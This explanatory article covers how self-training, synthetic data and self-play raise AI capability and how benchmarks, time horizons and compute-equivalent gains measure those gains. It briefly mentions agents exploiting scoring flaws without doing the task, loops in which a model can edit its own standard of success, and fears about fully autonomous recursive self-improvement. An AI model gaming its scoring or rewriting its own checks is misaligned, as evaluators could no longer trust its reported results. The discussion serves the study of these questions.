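# The empirical record of capability gains from AI-generated training data and self-improvement

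## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system's own output to make that system, or its successor, more capable. The output may be text used as training data, judgments about which answers are good, or changes to the program that does the training. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, which would design better ones in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion" (recounted in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). This was a thought experiment for decades, but parts of it are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to mid-2026 on systems that revise, grade, train or redesign themselves, and 74% of those papers date from 2026.

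Researchers use "self-improvement" to describe very different things, so we need more specific terms to tell them apart. It can refer both to a chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake and to an agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools and takes actions) that rewrites its own source code.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict each next word in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Generating text from the model is called sampling. A program draws a next word at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text,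 and repeats. Because the draw is random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains come increasingly from this stage. Fine-tuning, one way to do it, continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead has the model attempt tasks, gives each attempt a score, the reward, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The score comes from a verifier, which may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. (Chen and colleagues keep "verifier" for checks that guarantee correctness and call the others judges. The wider usage is handier here, with "outside check" for a verifier whose verdict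 does not come from the model in training.)

Suppose a model that can do a little arithmetic is given 1,000 addition problems. It writes out its working and an answer for each. A short program checks the answers against an answer key and keeps only the 400 that are right, along with their working. The model is then fine-tuned on those 400 solutions. After this one round, it might get 550 of the same problems right.

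*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a real counterpart to the example. It took GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and in each round had it solve 10,000 additions of numbers with one to five digits. It kept the worked solutions whose final answer matched the key and fine-tuned on them, starting each time from the original pretrained model, so the improved data carried over between rounds but the weights did not. At the start, with only a few examples to imitate, the model solved less than 1% of two-digit sums and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%. A version trained on 10,000 examples without any working reached 76.3%.

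Filtering of this kind is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues write the direction in which training pushes the weights as

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the model's working and answer, and $y_i$ is the answer in the key. $\nabla \log p$ is the change in the weights that would make this attempt more probable. $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the answers match and zero otherwise, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. *STaR* addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, letting it write working that led to it, and deleting the hint before training.

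### Where can new information come from?

Take the key away. The model answers its 1,000 problems and all 1,000 answers, right and wrong, go into the training set. In the formula the $\mathbb{1}$ disappears. What remains is the average of $\nabla \log p$ over the model's own samples, and that average is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always add up to one, whatever the weights. So the first step of training on raw samples pushes the model, on average, nowhere. Any particular batch differs a little from the average and the weights do drift, but nothing steers the drift towards correct sums. (Over many rounds it can end in model collapse, a loss of quality and variety.)

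This argument is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the new model depends on the truth about addition only through the old model's output, it cannot contain more information about addition than the old model did. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to self-training and calls a loop "information-closed" if it receives no fresh human data and no feedback from an environment or a fixed, independent verifier.

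The answer key brings a small amount of outside information into the loop. Marking an answer right or wrong adds at most one bit, so a round of 1,000 problems with one attempt each adds at most 1,000 bits. An environment can also supply outside information, without anyone preparing the answers. For example, the model can write a sum as a line of code for a computer to run, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own arithmetic. Human selection adds information too. A teacher who discards muddled working adds her own judgement to the data, and so, less visibly, does a research team that generates ten datasets and continues with the one that produced the best model.

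Computation is the awkward case, because a model can use it to get better at arithmetic without any outside signal about which answers are correct. Suppose a model answers each problem 50 times and then trains on its most common answer, with no answer key. If it is right 40% of the time on some problem, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the most common of its 50 answers will almost always be right. After training on these answers, the model can come close to that reliability in a single attempt.

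Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. On their account, the knowledge was already in the weights but took a lot of computation to extract, and training does that computation once and stores the result. They tested the search step with seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the one to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. This often beat the standard procedure of taking the most likely word at each step. In a smaller set of cases they then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, and it kept the gain. The fine-tuning method requires the model to already give good responses enough probability for them to appear in the sample, a condition they call coverage. Sharpening can also reinforce errors. If a model fails to carry the one in 60% of its attempts at a problem, the same wrong answer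 wins a majority vote, and training on that answer entrenches the mistake.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quantity called epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Classical information theory instead assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a game's rules already contain all their consequences. By that measure, AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules alone, learned next to nothing. Epiplexity, by contrast, can increase through computation alone. This seems a sound reply to the blanket claim that synthetic data cannot help. It gives less support to closed loops than one might hope, because AlphaZero's loop was not closed in the relevant sense. The rules of the game, rather than the program's own judgment, determined who won.

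*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which the task was to recover a hidden rule. Closed self-training stayed perfectly consistent with all the evidence it had accepted but hardly improved on the outside test, so such consistency is evidently not a sign of progress. A loop that chose its own queries and passed the results through an independent verifier reached an accuracy of 1.000, about 0.46 higher than closed self-training, and took five cycles on average to find the rule. However, the setting was artificial and had an exact verifier, so the result is not enough to support the paper's much broader claim that self-improvement will stay out of reach without symbolic methods.

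### The kinds of loop

Variations on the arithmetic example illustrate the main kinds of loop, listed roughly by how much of the work the AI does.

| Loop | In the arithmetic example | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by another model | A stronger model writes 1,000 worked sums and the weaker one trains on them | The other model's knowledge |
| The model's own raw text | All 1,000 answers go into training | The problems |
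| Answers the model judges itself | The model grades its answers, or takes a vote among them, and trains on the winners | The problems |
| Answers checked from outside | An answer key or a calculator picks the right ones | The problems and the verdicts |
| Problems the model invents | The model writes the sums as well as solving them | At most the verdicts |
| Changes to code or training methods | An AI agent rewrites the program that filters and trains, and keeps the version that scores best | The score, and usually the goal |

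The order of the table is rough. Outside checks come after self-judging, even though they leave less of the work to the model, because the more ambitious loops tend to rely on them.

Whether distillation (training on another model's text) counts as self-improvement is a matter of definition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows teacher models and outside verifiers, provided that the loop runs without people once it has started and each round builds on the last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies improvements by what lasts. A local improvement is not retained, as when a chatbot corrects a sum in mid-conversation. A persistent improvement carries over into later use, and recursive development changes the procedure that produces future updates.

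Chen and colleagues draw a different main distinction, between loops with a fixed external evaluator and loops that may also change the standard of success. In the arithmetic example, a model in the first kind of loop studies against the answer key, while a model in the second kind can edit the key. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the first group. Improvements are strongest where the check is strongest, as with proof checkers, and weakest where a model judges itself unaided. Only one annotator classified the papers, and the survey may miss the most advanced work because the leading laboratories publish only part of what they do.

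### Gain, breadth and continuation

Suppose the arithmetic model goes from 400 right answers to 550. If the test problems were new to it and the comparison was fair, it improved at arithmetic. This doesn't show whether it also got better at algebra or worse at writing letters, or whether the next round will bring another 150 right answers, five, or a loss. People often confuse these questions and take the first gain as proof of broader and continuing improvement.

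*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on all three for one method, R-Zero. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer is treated as correct. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, R-Zero raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 48.9%. Scores also rose outside mathematics, from 37.2% to 51.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by smaller amounts on two other general tests. The gains were uneven. Accuracy on problems from the American AMC competitions rose from 45.6% to 57.1%, but accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 6.4% to 4.1%. Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting, since a model that has only been pretrained can lose marks for not presenting its answer as the test expects.

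Over 15 rounds, accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and then fell to 28.9%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded (pass@8) dropped from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing the ability to find solutions it had found before. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise, plateau and decline in all six methods that they ran for 15 rounds. A team that stopped at round 4 would have correctly reported a gain but missed the later decline.

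Self-improvement compounds when each gain makes the next one easier. A model can improve in every round without compounding. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model for two rounds on its own verified output and concluded that the gains did not compound, although pass@8 rose in both rounds.

### What "recursive" adds

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) refers to self-improvement that compounds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who used it to mean that a system improves its ability to improve, as well as its performance at tasks. For example, getting better at arithmetic does not necessarily make a model better at training models.

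Laboratories and researchers use the term "self-improvement" in several senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Near the other extreme, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and continue working in its revised form. An agent that saves better instructions for its own future use would qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses an intermediate definition, in which AI contributes to its own research and development and better systems contribute more. It treats full autonomy as the case in which improvement could become explosive.

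OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" and mentions "full RSI" but defines neither, and it says that people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* says the team's purpose is to build systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research, which covers nearly the whole range. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by CityNews, shows the same split among outsiders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that a kind of RSI has been under way for years, since people already use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous kind and thinks building it may be the worst idea in human history.

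Two people using different definitions can thus disagree about whether RSI has begun at the same laboratory on the same day, and both can be right. The choice of definition also affects which research goals count as RSI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want the field to aim for "co-improvement", in which AI and human researchers do the research together. Under the strict definition, this partnership would never count as RSI, however fast it progressed.

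From here on, RSI has the broad sense, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI still, whether or not people take part. "Fully autonomous RSI" refers to the strict sense. Without a limit, the broad sense would include every use of AI by an AI company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, which a growing AI share of the work does not by itself show. The addition loop in *STaR* fails this test because getting better at addition does not improve the filter, the answer key or the training program. An agent that finds a faster way to train its successor might pass, if the successor is better at finding further speedups.

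## How do researchers measure a capability gain and compare it with earlier ones?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the usual score is the percentage of problems a model solves. Suppose self-training raises a model's score from 40% to 55% on one benchmark, while an earlier method raised an older model's score from 80% to 90% on an older benchmark. Researchers can't tell from these 15-point and 10-point gains which method achieved more, because a point is one percent of a particular set of problems, which may be easy or hard.

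A benchmark also can't distinguish between models if it is much too hard or too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, this tends to happen within one to three years, so no single test covers the whole history of the field.

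Points are uneven even within one test. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes only a twelfth of them. Some researchers therefore report error reduction, the share of earlier failures that the new model gets right on balance:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{1 - s_{\text{old}}}$$

This formula counts all remaining errors equally, although some are usually harder to remove than others. Some may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, so a model that goes from 95% to 97% has reached a perfect model's score, although the formula gives only 40%. Guessing also distorts low scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

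### One attempt or many

Because models sample their answers at random, a score also depends on how many attempts they get. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and pass@1 is simply $p$. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ samples would include a correct one:

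$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers among ten samples, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@8 scores. A model that solves every problem 40% of the time has a pass@8 of 98%, while one that always solves the same 40% of problems has a pass@8 of only 40%. If self-training turns the first model into one that always solves 55% of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@1 rises by 15 points and its pass@8 falls by 43. Whether that counts as a gain depends on the use. The change helps someone who wants one reliable answer, but it hurts a training loop that relies on occasional successes on hard problems, because the model now never solves 45% of the problems.

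A high pass@k is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. It can also be nearly meaningless, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@𝑘*, write that pass@k often produces unstable rankings of models when the number of samples is small. They propose instead estimating each model's underlying success probability and an interval around it.

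### From chess ratings to a common scale

In chess and Go there is no answer key, only opponents. The Elo rating system, which comes from chess, turns wins and losses into a number for each player. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Elo has no ceiling, so it doesn't saturate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that Elo has a real meaning in terms of winning chances but argues that this meaning doesn't extend beyond beating others. Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. A program that plays only its own earlier versions can gain hundreds of points by exploiting a weakness they all share, but may still lose to an outside opponent without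 that weakness.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies much the same idea to models and tests. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability, or ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. $\alpha_b$ is the discrimination, or slope, which sets how fast scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. Epoch gives the examples of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

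Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. If an old model scored 90% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y, then Y is harder, and researchers can use Y to compare the old model with a new one tested only on Y and Z. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

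Equal steps on the scale are meant to represent equal improvements. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because replacing the logistic curve with a different one would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. The change would be less likely to alter the order of the models than the distances between them.

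On November 4, 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. The new method, which Barry (2026) presented with Emilia Álvarez in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, starts from a wide range of possible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, and weights them by how well they account for the observed scores. Each model now gets an average and a 90% interval, except the two anchor models, which have no interval because the other models' uncertainty is measured relative to them. The statistical distribution cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch moves these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected to that step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of cutoff could matter because, on the logistic curve, the distance between 99.9% and 99.99% is greater than the distance between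 50% and 90%.

A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On the mathematics tests alone Astra scores 170, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 167. A loop that improves only mathematics could therefore raise a model's ECI without making it better at programming. Developers can also tune their models to the tests. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI.

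Researchers use a common scale partly to see whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the rate of improvement suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. But it also produced false positives in an average of 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. *General capability* suggests that a shared measurement artifact could explain the acceleration in two of them, ECI and time horizon, because people build benchmarks with current models in mind.

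### Time horizon

A time horizon expresses ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

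Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each model. The curve crosses 50% at $t = 2^{a/b}$, which is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human times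 are for someone new to the project, who would be slower than a person who knows the code.

Long tasks are scarce because having experts spend days on them is expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the others. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit was 2.3 times the central estimate, an improvement on the previous 4.4 times. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

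Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for existing models, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the original data, succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The fit can also inflate the 50% horizon. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and that reasonable alternative choices would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons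 by up to 100%.

Adjusting the human completion times changes the estimated growth rate less than it changes the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-estimated those times to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of tasks appears to affect the growth rate more than human timing does, since METR's new tasks had changed the recent doubling time by about 20%.

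Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. In data on 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A method that raised a weak model's time horizon within the two-to-30-minute range would look more impressive than it was.

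METR extended its tests again on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. This argument is mainly a reason not to treat a horizon on tidy, automatically scored tasks as a horizon on work in general, rather than evidence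 of an error in METR's arithmetic.

### Converting a gain into compute

Tom Davidson and co-authors proposed a different unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the new method's result with the old method. If the old method needs six times as much compute to reach the same score, the gain is sixfold. The unit is useful for comparing very different techniques, and its practical meaning is clear because compute costs money.

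It requires a scaling curve, which shows how performance rises with compute when the method stays the same. Ho and colleagues use

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is ability on their scale, $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $k$ is the benefit from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the method. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168.

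Now take the model that went from 40% to 55%. Its errors fell from 60% to 45%, an error reduction of 25%. To find the compute-equivalent gain, first turn the scores into ability by inverting the logistic formula. Assume that the benchmark has a slope $\alpha$ of 2 on Ho and colleagues' scale:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right] = \frac{0.606}{2} = 0.303$$

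GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on this scale, so the gain is a little under a third of that distance. The scaling curve then gives the amount of extra compute that would have raised ability by as much:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = e^{\Delta C/k} = e^{0.303/0.168} \approx 6.1$$

The same 15 points can be written in several units.

| Unit | Size of the gain | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
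| Benchmark points | 15 | Nothing |
| Error reduction | 25% | All errors count equally |
| Elo | About 105 points | Each problem is an opponent, and solving it is a win |
| ECI | 2.9 points with ARC-AGI's slope, 7.6 with WeirdML's | The gain would appear on other benchmarks too |
| Compute-equivalent gain | About 6 times | A slope of 2 and the average LLaMA scaling curve |

These two scores are not enough to calculate pass@8, which requires repeated attempts at each problem, or a time horizon, which requires data on how long the problems take people to solve.

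The sixfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The three LLaMA families had $k$ values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20. For the same improvement, the lowest value gives a gain of 12.5 and the highest gives 4.6. With a slope of 1 instead of 2, the gain becomes 37. Had the model gone from 80% to 95%, also 15 points, the original assumptions would have given a gain of about 103. Such a large number is a poor guide to what would happen if someone used 103 times the compute, because calculating it requires assuming that the curve stays the same far beyond the data. Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction a year, but their range ran from no reduction to fiftyfold.

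AI-generated data also makes training compute harder to count. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the calculation because a model's own training run does not include the compute used to train its teacher or to generate large amounts of synthetic data. An analyst who ignores that compute will credit the training method with an improvement that came partly from extra compute.

### What a credible comparison needs

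A measured gain may be unrelated to the self-improvement loop credited with it, so researchers need to rule out several ordinary explanations before converting the gain into any other unit.

- The baseline should have the same compute. Suppose that generating, checking and training on the new data cost half as much as the original training. The whole process then used 1.5 times the compute, and the sixfold gain shrinks to about fourfold. Better still is to spend that compute on a rival, such as longer ordinary training, and test both.
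- Both models should get the same number of samples. If the trained model takes a vote over 50 answers and the original model gets one attempt, the vote alone may explain the difference. It is also worth giving the original model 50 votes and comparing it with a single attempt by the trained one, which shows how much of the gain was already available through search.
- Some tests should lie outside the domain of training. A model that trained on mathematics should also face programming, factual questions and writing, with losses reported alongside gains. Epoch's measures of acceleration came mostly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.
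- The method should work on several base models. One model may improve because it had a particular weakness, such as the poor formatting that may explain part of R-Zero's gain. The LLaMA families show how much can depend on the choice: the annual saving in compute came out at 4 times with LLaMA 2 and 20 times with LLaMA 3.1.
- The test problems must not have leaked into the training data. With synthetic data a search for exact copies is insufficient, because a model that has seen a test question can write a paraphrase of it. Private or newly written problems are safer, and METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. It also looks for runs in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, first by automatic search and then by human review.
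- Nobody should pick the best checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model from some point in training, by its score on the final test. Imagine 15 rounds that achieve nothing, each tested on 100 problems with a true success rate of 40%. If chance affects each result independently, the best of the 15 will score about 48 or 49% on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on separate problems and running the final test once, or by reporting every round.

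Even with all of these in place, chance can account for much of a measured gain. If the rise from 40% to 55% came from one attempt at each of 100 problems, and the two results are statistically independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. With 1,000 problems, it runs from about 11 to 19. Developers' charts often make the uncertainty look smaller because their error bars show one standard error. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that these bars are only about half as long as those for a 95% interval.

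## How much did game-playing programs gain from self-play?

In self-play, a program trains on games it plays against copies of itself. Board games are the clearest case of large gains from self-generated data, because some programs went from random moves to superhuman play without training on any human games.

### Backgammon

The first striking success was TD-Gammon, a small neural network that estimated the likely result of a backgammon game from the position on the board. In training it played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position with the best estimate. After each move, the training program changed the weights $w$ by

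$$w_{t+1}-w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\lambda$ sets how far back a correction reaches. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% in one move, the earlier estimates were probably too low, and the formula raises them. At the end of the game the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so the estimates are corrected using real wins and losses.

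*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that TD-Gammon's network started from random weights. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human players. After 200,000 games of self-play, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of the board, so self-play alone did not produce that result. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

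Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they forced the program into varied positions. Without dice, he warned, a program might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), used no human games.

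The loop begins with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability $p$ for every move and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on these proposals. Before each move, it explores 1,600 lines of play, and at every branch it follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

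$Q$ is the average value so far of playing move $a$ in position $s$, $P$ is the network's probability for that move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $k$ is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts towards those that lead to high values. The moves' shares of the visits form a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ did.

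The program plays both sides using $\pi$, and the rules determine the winner, $z$. After that, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and gives the move 60% of its visits. Training raises the 10% towards 60%, and the next search can use its 1,600 lines to look further ahead. Each batch contained 25,000 games, and a new network replaced the old one in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

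Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same scheme and called it expert iteration. A fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow search, the expert. They applied it to Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and used roughly 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero.

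In one round of training by Anthony and colleagues, a network trained to copy a plain tree search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network guided the search, it beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. A better network therefore makes the search stronger, which produces better training data. Anthony and colleagues also say that the gain from each round is limited by how much the search improves on the network's play and how much of that improvement the network can learn.

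### How large were the gains?

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program had an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version.

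Only part of that 1,446-point lead came from self-play. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same set of games, each of two design changes added about 600 points. The rating also depends on search during play. The final network was rated only 3,055 when it played its first choice of move without any search.

AlphaGo Zero's results show that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network and was the stronger player at first, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, had a rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the match cannot show that starting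 from human games does harm.

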